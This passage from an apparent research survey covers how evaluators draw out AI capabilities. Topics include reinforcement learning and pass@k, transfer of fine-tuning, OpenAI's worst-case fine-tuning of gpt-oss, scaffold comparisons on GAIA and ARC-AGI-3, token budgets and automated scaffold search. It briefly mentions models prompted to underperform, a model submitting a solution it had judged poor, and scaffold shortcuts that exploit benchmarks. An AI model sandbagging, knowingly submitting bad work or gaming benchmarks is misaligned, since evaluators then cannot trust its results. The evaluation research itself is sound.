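|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48% | 55% |

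The trained model is nearly twice as good for someone who asks once, and much worse for someone who can check a hundred answers.

This loss must come from how training works in practice. In the ideal version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(R/β), so correct answers always gain probability at the expense of wrong ones and pass@k never falls. In practice, if the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 85% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, the easy problems keep changing the same weights. If training on them reinforces one approach that fails on hard problems, the model may stop using the rarer approaches that sometimes worked.

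Kim and colleagues also summarise several later studies that dispute how general the result is. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training did broaden coverage when an answer counted only if the reasoning behind it was valid. Checking the reasoning matters most at large k. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in a thousand attempts. Some of the base model's success at large k could therefore be luck, which can't be filtered out by grading only the final answer.

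Tools may also make a difference. Zhai and colleagues (2026) found broader coverage when models could use them. A model answering from memory has the same information on every attempt, but one that learns to search better can find documents that its base version almost never would have. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether tools belong in the baseline, a point on which METR disagrees with Li and Liu.

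In controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that gains in coverage depend on what the model saw in pretraining and how hard the training tasks are. This agrees with *Primitives and Paths*, where reinforcement learning on final answers helped only models that already reached some full solutions. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues on training that arranges problems in a curriculum. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning gives smaller gains on harder problems and favours tasks the model was already fairly good at. Adapting the number of attempts to each problem improved learning on the hard ones.

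Researchers disagree partly about what to count and partly about which training to test. Yue and colleagues' result is most convincing for ordinary training on problems without tools, where training does seem mainly to improve reliability. It doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, since changes to tasks, tools or sampling can give different results.

If an untrained model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, and someone has checked that the solution is sound, training may well make it solve that kind of problem regularly. Evaluators can therefore treat high-k results as a warning of what fine-tuning could achieve, without having to fine-tune the model themselves. Failure in several hundred attempts is less reassuring if outsiders could give the model tools or first train it on a sequence of easier problems.

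### From one mathematics benchmark to another

Morris and colleagues also tested transfer within one domain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 8,523 hard problems from a collection that includes GSM8K and MATH, then evaluated it on six benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy by number of trained parameters.

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
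|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

MATH500 consists of new items from a benchmark used in training, and full training raised the score on it by 13.6 points. Scores on the four benchmarks below it in the table rose by an average of 18.1 points, so the whole gain carried over to other mathematics tests. The exact ratio of the two gains means little, because the benchmarks leave different amounts of room for improvement and AIME has only 30 problems. The untrained and fully trained scores also come from a different study.

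Minerva Math needed a larger update than the other benchmarks. Training 13 parameters raised its score by only 1.4 points, compared with 10 on MATH500, but its gain caught up when 196 were trained. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, gaining 1.6 points from 63 parameters and 9.8 from 252. A very small update may fix a problem common to most of the benchmarks, such as stopping too soon, while Minerva Math requires a further correction. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the results are a reason not to assume that the smallest sufficient update for one benchmark will be enough for similar ones.

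Pretraining may have helped. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale tested, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's training data may have included similar problems. If so, part of the transfer between benchmarks reflects exposure to problems like those in all of them during pretraining, and gains might be smaller in a domain that the developers covered less thoroughly.

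### From mathematics to other subjects

The oldest evidence of broad transfer comes from instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks phrased as requests. Around 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models trained this way also got better at kinds of task left out of the training. The models had mostly learned to carry out a request instead of continuing its text, which applies to almost every task. Current chat models all go through some version of instruction tuning, so this gain is seldom still available to an evaluator.

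Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how fine-tuning on a few thousand instruction examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on a small group of chat evaluations, such as AlpacaEval and MT Bench. The improvement does not always carry over to more challenging abilities, which is why, according to the article, Meta would not train its Llama chat models on such a dataset alone.

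Researchers have since asked whether the training method affects transfer. Morris and colleagues cite recent findings that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning outside the training domain (Chu and colleagues, 2025) and causes less forgetting (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, Chu and colleagues trained a model on a card game in which it combines four cards to reach a target number, then tested it under a different rule for the value of the face cards. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse, apparently because the model had memorised solutions that depended on the old values.

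Huan and colleagues (2025) surveyed reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not gained correspondingly in other domains. Those models differed in many ways besides training method, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while the supervised ones often lost general abilities.

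A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces some of the answers the model already writes, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate someone else's writing on every token. Training on a mathematician's solutions could therefore disrupt how the model answers history questions. The choice of method seems to matter less when the same fault explains low scores across tasks. This was the case for the models prompted to underperform, and supervised fine-tuning on MMLU also improved their scores on other benchmarks.

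In an earlier study, *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to reason about causes and tried to specify which kinds of transfer to expect. A factual question asks what happened, and a counterfactual one asks what would have happened if the cause had been different. Their example model, Phi3-Mini, made far more errors on counterfactual questions. The researchers argue that held-out questions from the same problem can't show whether training has improved reasoning, because the model may be recalling the demonstrations, so they trained on some causal relationships and tested on others.

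Hüyük and colleagues also changed the measure of success. To judge whether a cause was necessary for an effect, a model has to get both the factual and the counterfactual question right for the same case. Two models could have identical error rates, each getting half of the factual and half of the counterfactual questions right, but differ in how often they judge necessity correctly. If a model gets both questions right in the same cases, it judges necessity correctly half the time. If it gets one right only where it gets the other wrong, it never does. The researchers therefore trained partly on dialogues that paired the two questions, so that the feedback rewarded consistent answers.

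Suppose rain makes a road wet and a wet road causes accidents. The study distinguishes four ways in which training could generalise:

- Common cause: from one effect of rain to another effect of rain.
- Common effect: from one cause of accidents to another cause of accidents.
- Inductive: from the two separate links to the overall link between rain and accidents.
- Deductive: from the overall link and one of the separate links to the remaining one.

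Inductive generalisation worked much better than deductive generalisation. The problems themselves may partly explain this. If rain affects accidents only through the wet road, the two separate links determine the overall one, but knowing that rain and wet roads both lead to accidents doesn't establish that rain wets roads. The result is still relevant to choosing development tasks, because it suggests that training on the component steps of a long task may transfer to the whole task better than training on the whole task transfers to its steps.

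### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Redwood Research describes capability-specific fine-tuning that can optimise any part of a model or anything added to it. One possible addition is a soft prompt, a sequence of trained numbers placed before the text.

OpenAI used fine-tuning of this kind in 2025 to assess risk before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It may have slightly raised the level of biological capability among open-weight models, but it did not substantially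 advance it. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This elicitation was tailored to each subject, so the conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's team trained the model compared with how well a later adversary could, not on whether gains transfer between subjects. A third subject would need its own training tasks and grader. If training methods improve, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't withdraw copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

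### Trained tasks and messy ones

Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning before release, so they may already have closed much of the elicitation gap on the kinds of task they train on, such as programming and mathematics. The results for o1-preview fit this explanation, since it did better with a plain question than GPT-4 did with an elaborate prompt. Success is harder to grade on messier work, such as running a small business or operating unfamiliar software, and developers have probably trained less on it. Models could be performing far below their capabilities on such work.

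On this argument, an evaluator could still limit the uncertainty by assuming that better elicitation would make a model perform as well on messy tasks as on those it was trained for. If the model reliably fixes bugs that take an expert four hours, the evaluator would assume that it could also do messy work that takes an expert the same time. This probably overestimates what most models could do, but overestimating them is safer than underestimating them.

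The first part of the argument is only partly right. Noukhovitch and colleagues improved learning on hard problems within a trained domain by changing only the sampling, which implies that ordinary training leaves some ability on those problems unused. A developer may therefore have closed the gap for typical programming tasks but not for the most difficult ones, which tend to matter most in a risk assessment. The comparison also holds only for a similar amount of inference compute, and someone willing to pay for far more attempts could get better results.

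The proposed limit could be too low, because programming may not be the model's strongest area. With good elicitation, a model trained on most of a field's published literature might do better on some tasks in that field than its programming would suggest. Human working time is also a rough way to match tasks, since a model can do one four-hour job easily and be unable to do another.

Poor results on messy tasks may come from weak elicitation or from a real lack of skill. Both could help explain why models have generally been worse at operating graphical screens than at writing code. Evaluators could investigate by fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small set of messy tasks, then testing the model on different messy tasks. If very little training produced a large gain on tasks that share no content with the training set, that would suggest the model already had the ability. Graders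 for messy tasks are hard to build, which is also why developers have trained models less on such tasks.

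## Comparisons of scaffolds around the same model

Training can teach a model to use tools well, but the scaffold determines which tools it has, which parts of its earlier work it can see and when it must stop. Researchers measure the scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds.

### One question, three scaffolds

Suppose a model is given a spreadsheet of a museum's yearly visitor numbers and asked how many people visited in the year the museum's current building opened. The model has to find the opening year on the web, look up that year in the spreadsheet, and reply with only the number.

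The simplest common design is the reason-and-act loop, or ReAct. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model writes a little reasoning and requests one action, such as a web search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model submits an answer. Here the model finds that the building opened in 1987, prints the row for 1987 and submits the figure in it, 412. This is wrong because the figures are in thousands, as stated in the column heading, which the model didn't print.

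In the first call of a planner-executor scaffold, the model gets the question but no tools, and writes only a plan. Its plan is for the executor to find when the present building opened (which may not be when the museum was founded), read the column headings, find the right row and answer with a number alone. A fresh conversation then begins with the question, the plan and the tools. Because the plan includes reading the headings, the model answers 412,000. But if the file lists financial years, the plan doesn't cover that, and the scaffold makes no second planning call.

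A planner-actor-rater scaffold adds a check. The planner writes a short plan, the actor uses the tools and submits 412, and the rater compares the answer with the question. If the rater notices the heading, it rejects the answer and gives a reason. The planner then revises the plan and the actor tries again. The same model plays all three roles, so the rater may approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

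Before each action, METR's Triframe scaffold calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated action. Checking actions before they run could prevent a mistake that the model can't undo, such as using up a limited number of queries, but each step needs many calls.

### METR's comparisons in 2024 and 2026

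In a 2024 study, METR used GPT-4 to compare the effect of OpenAI's post-training with the effect of METR's own work on scaffolds. The study used 195 tasks from 12 groups, including programming puzzles, broken servers and estimation questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

With a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python, the pretrained version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30%. METR then switched the scaffold around the June release to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at each step. A reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions picked the best one. With the most elaborate scaffold, the model solved 38%. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, since each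 score had a margin of about 6 points.

The tasks were held out, so those 8 points measure how much METR's earlier work helped on new tasks. METR did not tune a scaffold to these tasks, so the study can't show how much more that would have added. The 25-point figure probably overstates the gain from post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model. METR had also chosen some groups of tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents.

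METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain version did very poorly until METR added its own code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. In METR's terms this failure was spurious, because a command that never finishes can ruin a run no matter how capable the model is.

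Commercial coding scaffolds have since had far more engineering than METR's. METR (2026) tested whether they give models longer time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7%, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

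Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers optimised them for their own models. But people mostly use them interactively, with someone checking the work, and parts of their design did not suit a task without a user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

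METR acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were rough and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do better in Codex. METR had also tried commercial scaffolds with earlier models and seen no major improvement. Its preliminary results suggest that the best general scaffold depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

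*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports a 29-point difference between a simple scaffold and the best public one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to reconcile with METR's small differences. The 29 points come from a public leaderboard, where many teams had tuned scaffolds to one benchmark, and the comparison uses only the best result. The simple scaffold also stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. METR, by contrast, compared scaffolds that were not built for its tasks.

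The same paper also forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. For Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The paper attributes the smaller gap on Cybench to far fewer people having worked on it. If so, the gap on a popular benchmark reflects the work people have put into that benchmark as much as it reflects the model.

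### Five models on GAIA

Starace's study is the most detailed of these comparisons. He pre-registered it, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. He ran the three designs described above on 139 GAIA questions, with each of five models making three attempts per question. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts, calculated from his counts after excluding the runs spoiled by the software defect.

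| Model | Level 1, ReAct | Level 1, planner-executor | Level 1, planner-actor-rater | Level 2, ReAct | Level 2, planner-executor | Level 2, planner-actor-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 24.5 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 55.8 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
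| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models.

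The Level 2 result for Opus depends entirely on its poor score with ReAct, which had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the gap between them is 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku. With equal tools, the Claude results are much closer to the original prediction. Gemini, with an 11-point gap at Level 2, doesn't fit any simple rule about capability.

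The comparison with equal tools also gives the clearest evidence that the best design depends on the model. Haiku did far better with the planner-actor-rater scaffold at both levels. Gemini did better with the planner-executor, especially at Level 2, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better with it. Starace concludes that it is unsafe to apply a finding about scaffolds from one model family to another. Even within the Claude family, an evaluator who chose the planner-executor because it suited Opus would have halved Haiku's score at both levels.

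Contrary to Starace's expectation, planning ahead did not help most on questions with attached documents, such as the museum example. However, only 16 questions had such documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all of the Level 2 ones with ReAct. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains from structured scaffolds. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 4,800 output tokens per attempt and the other two designs about 3,000. ReAct also made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the planner-actor-rater and 6 for the planner-executor, though a browser may need several calls where a search tool needs one.

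Runs with the two structured scaffolds also recovered more often after a tool failed. At Level 2, attempts that included a tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with the planner-actor-rater, 51% with the planner-executor and 38% with ReAct. A rater might notice the effects of an error, and a written plan might remain usable after one, but the study did not test either explanation.

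The study has other weaknesses besides the unequal tools. Starace had planned to turn reasoning on but left it off to control costs. A separate planning call may partly replace the reasoning a model would otherwise do, so planning could help less in normal use. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the missing runs used Claude models. Many of the missing runs failed after the software compressed the earlier conversation, which suggests they were long. Leaving them out may therefore remove some harder questions and make the structured scaffolds look better than they are, so the true gap for Opus may lie between the earlier figures of 14 and 28 points. A single independent researcher did the work, using questions whose answers are public.

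Scores can shift this much while the order of the models stays mostly the same. According to Starace, Ndzomga (2026) evaluated 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left rankings stable. Starace's own Level 2 results fit this only in part. Haiku came last and Sonnet fourth with every scaffold, but GPT-5.5 led with ReAct, Gemini with the planner-executor and Opus with the planner-actor-rater, though Opus loses its lead if the spoiled runs count as failures. Any of these scaffolds would probably do for sorting models into strong and weak, but the choice of scaffold matters when naming the best model or judging whether one has passed a fixed threshold.

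### Scaffolds that lose information

The largest recent difference came from changing how much of its earlier work a model could see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

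OpenAI changed both settings. The new scaffold kept the reasoning between moves and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but the explanation is plausible. The company trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and without it GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again at every move.

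In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a second scaffold that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

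More spending can't explain the improvement, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was turned off, whereas its score with the standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Perhaps the extra reasoning before each move partly made up for plans the model had lost.

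ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they have different uses. The standard scaffold gives models from different companies the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing them. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more relevant to someone who wants to know what users could achieve. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW's own launch coverage had repeated, used the adapter for Astra and the standard scaffold for Sol. With the standard scaffold for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

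METR counts losing part of the instructions as a spurious failure. Losing the model's reasoning is much like that, so the repair should help on almost any long task. It has now helped two OpenAI models on this benchmark, but these tests don't show how much it would help models from other companies, or on tasks where the model can already see what it needs to know from the current state of the work.

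A scaffold can also omit part of the question from some of the model's calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, asking each question both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's stated opinion. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers. The final call includes the whole question, but most of the calls that answer the parts omit the multiple-choice options.

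Across 60,112 scored responses, map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while ReAct and a scaffold with a critic each changed it by less than 1 point. A likely cause of the drop is that map-reduce left out the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, though some of that change may come from the different grading methods he used for the two formats.

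The small effect of ReAct offers limited reassurance, because Gringras's version called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which it did in about a quarter of the recorded cases. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, much as it did without a scaffold. The averages also combine opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the overall variation in results, but it can still have large effects on particular models.

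These benchmarks measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but they still bear on whether a result obtained without a scaffold will hold with one. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption that it will "scaffold-generalization". They argue that it is doubtful because a questionnaire gives the model a short description and a few possible answers, while an agent receives long streams of messages and files and acts through tools. They regard the question as empirically open. Gringras's experiment covers only part of it, because his models were still answering questions and could not act on the outside world.

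### How much computation each run may use

Two scaffolds can differ in score just because one lets the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) isolated this effect by raising the token limit of a single ReAct-style scaffold. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain when the token limit was raised from the largest in common use to the largest they tested.

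| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

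The small gains in software engineering partly reflect the large budgets that evaluators already use there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the budget from just 1 million tokens to 10 million improves results on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, more tokens barely helped, even from a very low starting budget. The average for FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

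Larger token budgets matter most on long tasks. AISI finds that in computer security and software engineering, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On shorter security tasks, one recent model reliably handled work that takes a person about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

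Newer models usually benefit more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that these models solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A scaffold comparison at an old budget could therefore become less informative with each generation of models, because more of the tasks they could solve would need a larger budget.

Some of the gain from a longer run comes from extra chances to answer. The scaffold allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any of them was correct, much as pass@k does. Scoring the best submission instead of the first raised results by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it. Testing an attack on a server naturally provides this kind of feedback, but asking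 a factual question usually doesn't.

The token budget can also change which scaffold scores higher. In a hypothetical case, a simple loop might solve 50% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 52% with 10 million, while a scaffold with several raters solves 40% with 1 million and 65% with 10 million. The loop would lead by 10 points at the smaller budget and trail by 13 at the larger one. Testing at a single budget would miss this, so researchers need to compare curves of score against tokens.

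METR checked whether a shortage of tokens was hiding an advantage for Claude Code. It first gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, then plotted how the results would have looked at lower limits. Claude Code's curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed, which makes it unlikely that the 8 million limit had hidden an advantage.

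Researchers also have to decide whether to use the tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that several separate attempts helped most on questions that need no tools, and least on tasks in which the model works step by step in a persistent environment, such as a code repository. Each new attempt at a long task has to repeat the early steps before it can make progress.

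### Does any scaffold win everywhere?

No design in these studies was best for all models and tasks. The planner-executor gave Gemini its highest GAIA scores and Haiku its lowest. Products built for coding did no better than general loops on METR's tasks. Extra roles and checks have helped some models and hurt others, while restoring missing information or working tools has generally given more dependable gains.

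A comparison that uses the same model throughout can show that a whole scaffold caused a difference in score, provided the tasks, tools and budget are also the same. It usually can't show which part of the scaffold was responsible, because prompts, memory and control flow change together. Even OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3, which describes changing only two settings, gives a score only for both changes together. To learn whether planning itself helps, researchers would have to remove the planning call and keep everything else the same, including the amount of computation.

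Agreement between two scaffolds doesn't show that a model has reached its limit, since both may leave the same ability unused. On ARC-AGI-3, two scaffolds that both discarded the model's reasoning could have given similar low scores, and an evaluator might have concluded that the model could do no better. Reading the transcripts is a better safeguard, and it is how OpenAI found the problem.

Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold on any benchmark to see whether the score depends heavily on the scaffold. An evaluator who then reports each model's score with its better scaffold should pick that scaffold using development tasks. This matters even more when a program generates and tests hundreds of scaffolds.

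## Automated search for better scaffolds

Engineering a scaffold by hand is slow, and engineers may have to redo much of the work when a new model arrives. Coding agents can now do this work. They read the transcripts of failed runs, rewrite the scaffold's code and test the result, dozens of times. But testing so many versions on the same few tasks carries a greater risk of overfitting than engineering a scaffold by hand.

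### How the search works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a search loop that several later studies reuse. It involves two models. The executor attempts the tasks, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The proposer is a coding agent, in this case Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and it edits the scaffold around the executor. The search runs as follows:

1. Run one or more starting scaffolds on the search set. Save the code, scores and full transcripts of each in its own folder.
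2. Let the proposer look through all the folders, opening whatever files it likes.
3. The proposer works out what went wrong and writes one or more new scaffolds, each a Python program.
4. Check that each program runs at all, then test it on the search set and save the results in a new folder.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically about 20 times.
6. Keep the scaffold with the best search-set score, or several if cost matters as well as accuracy, and test it on held-out tasks.

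GEPA also learns from transcripts, but it edits only prompts and looks at a few runs at a time. Here the proposer can compare every earlier attempt. In one run it read a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between code and transcripts. On a text classification problem, the best scaffold reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read the transcripts, compared with 41.3% when it saw only code and scores and 38.7% when it also saw summaries of the runs.

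A run on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the proposer uses them. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built scaffold. The proposer's first two versions each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt, and they lowered the score by 5.6 and 6.7 points. The proposer attributed the drops to the prompt, which told the agent to clean up after itself, and concluded that the agent had been deleting things it still needed. The next version restored the old prompt and scored only 1.1 points below the starting scaffold. Three more changes also lowered the score.

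On its seventh try, the proposer kept the existing code and added one command that runs before the first call to the model. The command lists the machine's files, programming languages and package managers, and the scaffold puts this list in the prompt. This became the best version, and the change helped on 7 of the 89 tasks. Most of those need specialised software, such as a chess engine, and an agent would otherwise spend its first few turns finding out what was installed.

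This fix repairs a spurious failure by METR's criteria, because the missing information could go into every prompt. It should therefore help on other command-line tasks too, but the experiment can't confirm this because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for scaffolds and to score them. The final scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard, which is about one and a half more tasks. Other teams on the leaderboard had also tuned their scaffolds to these tasks, so the result is decent evidence that automated search can match human engineers on a benchmark, but not that its gains transfer to other tasks.

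### Testing the scaffolds elsewhere

Lee and colleagues did test transfer in two other experiments. In one, the search tuned a scaffold for GPT-OSS-120B on three classification datasets, which involve predicting criminal charges from case descriptions (LawBench), diseases from symptoms, and the chemical ingredients of a product. The winning scaffold lists every possible label, shows the most relevant solved example for each, and then pairs similar examples that have different labels. On new items from the same datasets, it averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best human-designed scaffold for the problem. Most of this lead came from LawBench, and the winning scaffold was 2 points behind ACE on the chemistry dataset.

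The same scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search had never used, compared with 70.2% for ACE, so its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9. It had or tied for the highest score on six of the nine. Its gains were uneven. It averaged 3.5 points more than an ordinary prompt containing 32 examples, but nearly half of that gain came from one dataset about why scientific papers cite each other. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, it scored 3.3 points lower than the ordinary prompt.

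The other experiment tested transfer between models. For hard mathematics problems, the automated search produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems in a collection of about 535,000 and adds them to the prompt, with different rules for geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Lee and colleagues chose it by its score with GPT-OSS-20B, then tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems with that model and four others. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by about 5 points on average for the other four, so the gain carried over to new models. However, a plain keyword search over the same collection raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points across the five models, compared with 4.7 for the tuned scaffold. Most of the gain therefore came from looking up similar problems rather than from the rules the automated search had developed.

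### Taking a gain apart

Ding and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much of a search-set gain could carry over. They applied it to three search systems: Meta-Harness; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions; and AHE, which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. They examined 25 combinations, using 11 executor models and four benchmarks.

For each one they built two extra scaffolds for comparison. One is the original scaffold with as much inference compute as the tuned scaffold uses. The other is the tuned scaffold with its shortcuts disabled, a shortcut being anything that exploits how the benchmark was made instead of helping with the task. If S is the search-set score, H₀ the original scaffold and H the tuned one, then

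O = S(H) − S(H with shortcuts disabled)

T = S(H₀ with matched compute) − S(H₀)

G = S(H with shortcuts disabled) − S(H₀ with matched compute)

The total gain, S(H) − S(H₀), is the sum of O, the part attributed to overfitting; T, the part attributed to test-time scaling (extra inference compute by itself); and G, the remainder. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes how to match the compute, and a person checks both. Because the audit can miss shortcuts, O is a lower bound on overfitting, and G is an upper bound on the improvement that could generalise.

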